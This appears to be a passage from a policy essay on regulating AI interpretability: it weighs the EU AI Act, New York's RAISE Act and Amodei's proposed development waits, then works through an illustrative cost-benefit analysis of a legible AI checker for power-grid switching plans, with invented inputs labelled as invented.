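Drug companies can bear this partly because patents keep competitors from copying the product. An AI developer has no such protection, and a model that waited seven years would be worthless. Drug trials also measure harm in a few thousand volunteers before millions of people take the drug, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, as long as trials show that they work and are acceptably safe. AI law that followed this model would not require legibility, so an opaque system with good test results would pass.

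Aviation regulation comes closer to requiring a design that people can read. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs have to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test its decision logic thoroughly. Software has to meet 71 objectives if its failure could destroy the aircraft, 26 if its failure would be minor, and none if it cannot affect safety.

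A regulator could copy this scale and require legibility only where a failure would be catastrophic. But an ordinary neural network cannot be traced in this way, because no engineer wrote its weights to meet a requirement. Requiring such tracing would therefore amount to banning opaque models in those roles. Developers could comply much more easily by combining an opaque planner with a small, legible checker, since only the checker would have to be traceable.

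### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Developers can meet these requirements without understanding the model's internal representations.

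The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are not yet in force, come slightly closer to what is needed. They require that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The rules could cover the grid planner if it serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. But an opaque planner could probably comply if it came with clear instructions, error rates and a list of conditions in which it fails, and if the engineers could make sense of its plans.

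New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Amodei groups it with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, under which developers disclose their procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Such a law can make a developer admit that it cannot interpret its model, but does not require it to build an interpretable one.

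Cost estimates for these laws are a poor guide to the cost of a legibility requirement. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. These estimates cover documents, data checks and oversight, and they predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models. They are also far smaller than the overhead of a sparse model with a k of 100, which is 9,900%.

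The size of penalties matters too, since a company may prefer to pay them rather than comply. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's fines might persuade a company to file a report, but not to spend billions on a different kind of model. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate.

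### A compulsory wait

Amodei's proposals go well beyond disclosure. His June essay called for tests by government-approved evaluators and a power to block unsafe models. In November he added rules on what companies do with models before release. KTVU reports that he wants to block the training or deployment of models whose abilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants a law that bars a company for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

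Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day version of the wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can study each new model. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei's comparison with a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

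Suppose, as before, that each new model makes research 20% faster. A company that waits 60 days then loses 10 days of progress, and one that waits 90 days loses 15. With three such models a year, the yearly loss is 30 to 45 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 90 to 135 days. The wait therefore delays a company most once AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

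A wait of fixed length gives legible designs no advantage. A regulator could give them one by ending the wait early for any model whose internals independent experts had read and checked. In the example with 20% faster research, a legible design would then save up to 45 days a year. This saving, like Anthropic's six-week delay, makes up for a k of only about 1.4. The exemption would give a developer a reason to choose the more legible of two designs with similar costs, but it would not cover the extra cost of a sparse model.

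For any such exemption, regulators would need a test of legibility that companies could not easily game. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports and audits will have any effect if a company follows only the letter of the rules. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its real decisions. A developer could likewise display neat labels that the model does not use. The regulator would therefore need independent evaluators to test the labels by changing entries inside the model.

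### The case against

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects that rules like Amodei's favour the companies that ask for them, which he calls regulatory capture. He wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) that compliance is a fixed cost that a big laboratory can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that such a cost doesn't suit the many small custom models that businesses use.

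A rule that applies to everyone would burden startups most, as Sacks argues. An audit that costs $5 million adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Amodei's June proposal largely avoids this by requiring tests only for models above a threshold of computing power. Axios gives a different reply to Sacks: safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download and modify them until few safeguards remain. The two replies conflict, because a threshold that protects startups also exempts the small models that worry safety advocates. A legibility requirement would make it harder to decide whether to exempt small models, since naming and checking a model's concepts is also largely a fixed cost.

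Sacks also expects long queues. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compared a federal testing body in August 2026 to the American offices that issue driving licences, said that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and concluded that China would win. A wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than that, but under Amodei's plan a qualified agency could extend it. The queue might be shorter if several licensed private evaluators shared the work, which Amodei's June essay allows. In the same essay, Amodei supports part of Sacks's case by complaining that drug regulation is too slow and could hold up cures that AI discovers.

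Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the plan's weak point is the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That may be a fair criticism of the November essay, but in June Amodei had proposed limiting the power to block models to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It is fair to ask whether such limits would hold, particularly as the Pentagon has already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over its safeguards.

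Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, it would not matter how much competitiveness the covered systems lost by being legible, unless the ban exempted systems that people could read well enough to control.

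An alternative to new rules is to hold companies liable for the harm they do. Amodei wants both, and says obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But liability works poorly for the largest risks, because no company could pay for a $100 trillion loss. A company with $130 billion to lose has no financial reason to prevent the other 99.87% of the damage, so it will spend too little on precautions. This underspending is the strongest economic argument for making precautions compulsory.

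A federal law has become more likely since the Democrats' victories in the November midterms, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But Axios pointed out in early December that Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

### Developers outside the rule

A rule can reduce the risk from the companies it covers and increase the risk from the rest. If it reduces the first by a and increases the second by b, the break-even condition becomes

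$$(a - b) \times L > C$$

Suppose the $50 billion requirement reduces the risk from American developers by 0.08 percentage points. That alone would pass the 0.05 test. But if the requirement causes Chinese developers to take the lead and their systems add 0.05 points of risk, the net reduction is 0.03 points and the requirement fails. People would use a smaller b if they think Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, or a larger b if they fear what an authoritarian government would do with the lead.

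InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports President Trump's case for lighter rules. Amodei's answer is to slow developers abroad as well. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as wanting to combine regulation at home with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and stronger protection against theft and distillation. He supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

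Export controls reduce b only if they work, and Chinese companies already avoid some of them by renting chips abroad. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese progress depends heavily on following American models, slower American releases would themselves keep b small. Either way, the size of the tax matters. On the earlier estimates, an American developer with a k above about 4 would fall behind its Chinese rivals unless it could stop distillation. American companies would therefore lose their lead under a law that required legible frontier models at a k of 100, even if it treated them all alike. Requiring a legible checker for a few dangerous uses would impose a far smaller tax.

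Regulators can apply their rules to foreign developers that sell in their market. The European AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a Chinese developer that wants European customers has the same duties as an American one. This protects European buyers and keeps competition in that market fair. It does not protect against a system that a foreign company or government uses only at home, or a model that anyone can download. A country would need an agreement with other governments to address those risks, and a way to check that they were keeping it.

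## One design assessed from start to finish

Suppose a developer proposes a legible planning model, which represents the world in named concepts that people can check and plans with them. The developer is considering using it as a general assistant, which would compete with the leading AI models, and as a checker of switching plans for an electricity grid. A switching plan lists, in order, the breakers and lines that staff will open and close to take equipment out of service safely. The design and most of its figures are invented, and each input below is labelled as invented or sourced.

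### As a general assistant

The baseline is the opaque assistant that the developer would otherwise train. The legible version needs 30 times as much training compute to match it, and the developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Both figures are invented, but the four-month lead is in line with Amodei's "rarely more than a few months."

The remaining input is g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Its value of 15 is the product of the fivefold growth in training compute reported by Epoch AI and a threefold gain from algorithms reported in a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The lag formula then gives a delay of 15 months, far longer than the four-month lead, so the design fails unless rivals also hold back.

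The threefold figure may be out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold, including improvements made after pre-training. If compute grows fivefold a year, g would be 80 to 300. The table shows the lag in months for these values and for a g of 12, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range for compute growth multiplied by the threefold gain.

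| Training multiplier (invented) | g = 12 | g = 15 | g = 80 | g = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 16 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 300 | 28 | 25 | 16 | 12 |

Every lag in the table is longer than four months, so the developer can reach a verdict without a better estimate of either number. At a g of 15, the verdict would reverse only if the multiplier were below 2.5. With a multiplier of 30 and the same g, the lead would have to be longer than 15 months to reverse the verdict.

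Coordination could provide that time, but a law that covered only American companies probably would not, since most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind. The assistant also costs five times as much to run (an invented figure), which is an overhead of 400%, compared with the roughly 20% that OpenAI accepted for monitoring. If a rule only delayed everyone, customers could choose a cheaper opaque assistant when the delay ended, so coordination would also have to make rivals bear a similar running cost.

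### As a checker of switching plans

The American operator in this example prepares 10,000 switching plans a year (an invented figure). *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes which extra lines to open after a safety shutoff has forced others out of service. A similar system could produce some of the operator's plans, and existing grid-analysis tools can then verify them. The legible model would add another check, and its baseline is an ordinary, opaque model trained to do the same checking.

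A checker has to examine each switching plan twice, once the day before and again just before the switching, because grid conditions can change in between. On 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp switched off a 500-kilovolt line in Wyoming for planned work. Within six seconds, the region lost 33 transmission lines and about 1,120 megawatts of demand. More than 250,000 customers lost power, some for as long as 9.5 hours. According to *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a joint report by the grid reliability bodies WECC and NERC, studies the day before had found no problem, but the switching started almost five hours late, when more power was flowing through the area.

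PacifiCorp ran a simulation that morning, and it raised no alarm. The company had never enabled the low-voltage alarms for the substations concerned, and 43% of the generators in its model lacked proper limits on how much they could support the voltage. The results still showed that the voltage at one end of the line would fall to 450 kilovolts, which would normally count as a violation.

This weakens the case for the legible checker, because the information was already readable to engineers and nobody noticed it. Enabling the alarms and correcting the model would cost far less than $60 million. The operator should therefore credit the legible checker only with preventing outages that would still happen after those repairs to its existing tools. It should also exclude outages caused by mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. NERC's *Verification of Apparatus State within Switching Procedures*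 describes a case where part of a circuit breaker failed to open and staff did not check it. Their next step tripped six 230-kilovolt lines and three generators, and no check of the plan would have prevented that.

### What the checker costs

The ordinary checker costs $2 million to train, so the legible one, at 30 times as much, costs $60 million. Both figures assume training from scratch. If the job needed the abilities of a general language model, the developer could cheaply fine-tune an existing opaque model but would have to build a legible one first. Building it would cost $1.5 billion, at 30 times the estimated $50 million for GPT-4's training compute.

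Gao and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid some of this expense by trying to understand only part of what an ordinary model does. The developer could train a sparse model alongside the ordinary one on a narrow but important set of tasks. They had deception and similar behaviour in mind, and have not tested the idea on anything like a power grid.

The table gives the extra yearly costs, with the cost of training spread over five years and interest ignored. The last column shows the case where ten similar operators share the cost of training. They can't share the labour of checking concepts, because many of the concept entries describe each operator's own lines and transformers.

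| Extra cost | Inputs | Origin | One operator alone | Each of ten operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $58 million over five years | Invented | $11.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Running | The role takes 2% of a $10 million compute budget, and its cost rises fivefold | Invented | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Checking concepts | 3,000 concepts a year, at eight hours each and $150 an hour | Number invented; time borrowed from Gao and colleagues' day per circuit; hourly rate from METR | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
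| Plans the model cannot assess | 5% of plans, at eight hours each and $150 an hour | Invented, except the hourly rate | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | | | $16.6 million | $6.2 million |

Running the design adds only 8% to the operator's compute bill. Labour costs over five times as much as that extra compute, and for an operator acting alone, training costs more than everything else combined.

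### What a prevented outage is worth

To justify these totals, the legible checker has to prevent outages that the ordinary checker would not, and those outages would have to cost a single operator at least $16.6 million a year, or each of the ten at least $6.2 million a year.

Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) used a survey of Texas customers to estimate what a power cut costs them. The average cost per megawatt-hour not supplied is $35,685 in a one-hour cut, $13,340 in a four-hour cut and $10,435 in an eight-hour cut. At the four-hour value, a single operator would have to prevent the loss of about 310 megawatts for four hours every year. An outage as large as Wyoming's would cost about $60 million if it lasted four hours on average (the duration is invented), or $93 million if it lasted eight.

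The cost depends even more on who loses power. If only Texas households were affected, the eight-hour outage would cost $13 million. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, 2025) uses surveys from other parts of the United States to put the cost of an eight-hour outage at $2,650 per megawatt-hour for households and $55,000 for other customers. At those values, the same outage would cost $258 million if each group accounted for half the lost demand. An operator should use its own mix of customers and the latest version of the calculator, which now draws on more responses and seven additional factors, according to Berkeley Lab's *ICE Calculator 2* (2026).

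Suppose that, even with repaired tools, one dangerous plan reaches the checker every five years at each operator and would cause a $60 million outage if not caught. The ordinary checker catches 30% of such plans and the legible one 90%. (The frequency and both percentages are invented.) The legible checker is worth $7.2 million a year more to each operator than the ordinary one (0.2 × 0.6 × $60 million). This is less than half of what it would cost one operator alone but slightly more than it would cost each of the ten, so the design is worth its cost only for the group.

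### What would reverse the verdict

In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, HM Treasury asks analysts to calculate switching values. A switching value is the value of an input at which a proposal stops being worth the money. The table gives the switching value of each input for the group of ten, with the other inputs held fixed.

| Input | Central value | The design fails if it is | What is known about the range |
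|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans that get through | One in 5 years | Rarer than one in 5.8 years | Varies widely between operators |
| Extra share caught | 60% | Below 51% | Nothing yet |
| Cost of one outage | $60 million | Below $51 million | $13 million to $258 million |
| Operators sharing the training | 10 | 5 or fewer | Depends on the market |
| Training multiplier | 30 | Above 56 | 10 to 300 (invented) |
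| Running multiplier | 5 | Above 10 | 100 to 1,000 for sparse models |
| Concepts to check each year | 3,000 | Above about 3,900 | Nothing yet |
| Plans it cannot assess | 5% | Above about 14% | Nothing yet |

The running multiplier is the most worrying input. If it were 100, the low end of Gao and colleagues' range, each operator would pay an extra $19.8 million a year in running costs alone. The developer would need a much cheaper form of legibility than the one Gao and colleagues used.

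The limit on plans that the model cannot assess is probably too generous, because it is based only on the engineers' time. In the two months before the Wyoming failure, the regional coordinator's software had failed to solve about 64 cases in the area, and further study had found no real problem in any of them. When the software warned about the line on the day of the failure, the coordinator doubted the warnings and did not tell PacifiCorp to wait. WECC and NERC list this loss of confidence in the software among the causes. In the example, 5% of plans means about 83 unassessed cases every two months. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but engineers might well start ignoring the checker long before the share of unassessed plans reached 14%.

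The design would fail if costs were 17% higher than expected, which could happen even if no single estimate were badly wrong. HM Treasury warns that projects typically cost more, take longer and deliver less than their planners expect, and requires an explicit adjustment based on past errors. Planners have no past errors to draw on for a first-of-its-kind AI system, so the operators should treat this narrow pass as a reason to run tests before they commit $60 million.

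### Which test to buy first

The operators should start by searching their own records for dangerous plans. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that switching-error rates differ by a factor of about ten among utilities, so an operator can learn very little about its own rate from an average. If each operator spent 300 hours at $150 an hour reviewing its records from the past ten years, the total cost would be $450,000, less than 1% of the cost of training the legible model.

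Reviewers would sort past failures into those that repaired tools would have prevented, those that came from carrying out a sound plan badly, and those that a better check of the plan might have caught. If the central estimate is right, they should find about 20 in the last group across all ten operators. If they find fewer than about 12, the benefit would not cover the labour of checking concepts and reviewing unassessed plans, and lower computing costs could not make the design worthwhile.

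If the records are encouraging, the next step is a pilot at a hundredth of the full training cost, or $600,000 for the legible model and $20,000 for the ordinary one. A good test set would mix the dangerous plans from the records with safe ones. The pilot would measure the running multiplier, the extra share of dangerous plans that the legible model catches and the share it cannot assess. The developer should keep the test plans out of the training data, and engineers should check that the labels accurately describe the model's entries.

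The developer has little reason to run a pilot for the general assistant yet, because narrowing the multiplier from 10–300 to 20–40 would not change the verdict. A pilot would be worth running only if the developer had some reason to expect a multiplier below 2.5, or if governments were seriously considering a delay of more than a year.

### A one-page reporting form

The form below is filled in for both uses. S marks a sourced input, and I marks an invented one. Unmarked figures are calculated from the inputs.

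| Entry | General assistant | Checker for ten grid operators |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Answer general requests at the level of leading models (I) | Check 10,000 switching plans a year for each operator, twice each (I) |
| Unconstrained baseline | The developer's own opaque assistant (I) | An opaque checker costing $2 million to train (I), used with repaired analysis tools |
| Training cost | 30 times the compute, range 10 to 300 (I); a lag of 15 months, range 10 to 25, at g = 15 (S) | $60 million, range $20 million to $600 million |
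| Performance cost | 400% more compute per use (I); loss of ability not measured | 8% more compute for the operator; 5% of plans not assessed (I); range not measured |
| Labour | Not estimated | $4.2 million a year for each operator |
| Lead or legal setting | Four-month lead (I); no coordination | Regional monopolies; no rule requires a legible checker (I) |
| Benefit needed | Not estimated | $6.2 million a year in avoided outages for each operator, range $5.4 million to $17 million as the training multiplier varies |
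| Verdict | Fails | Passes narrowly; fails for one operator alone |
| What would change it | A multiplier below 2.5, a lead above 15 months, or rules that impose similar costs on rivals | A running multiplier above 10, fewer than six operators, or dangerous plans rarer than one in 5.8 years |
| First test to buy | None yet | A search of ten years of switching records, for $450,000 (I) |
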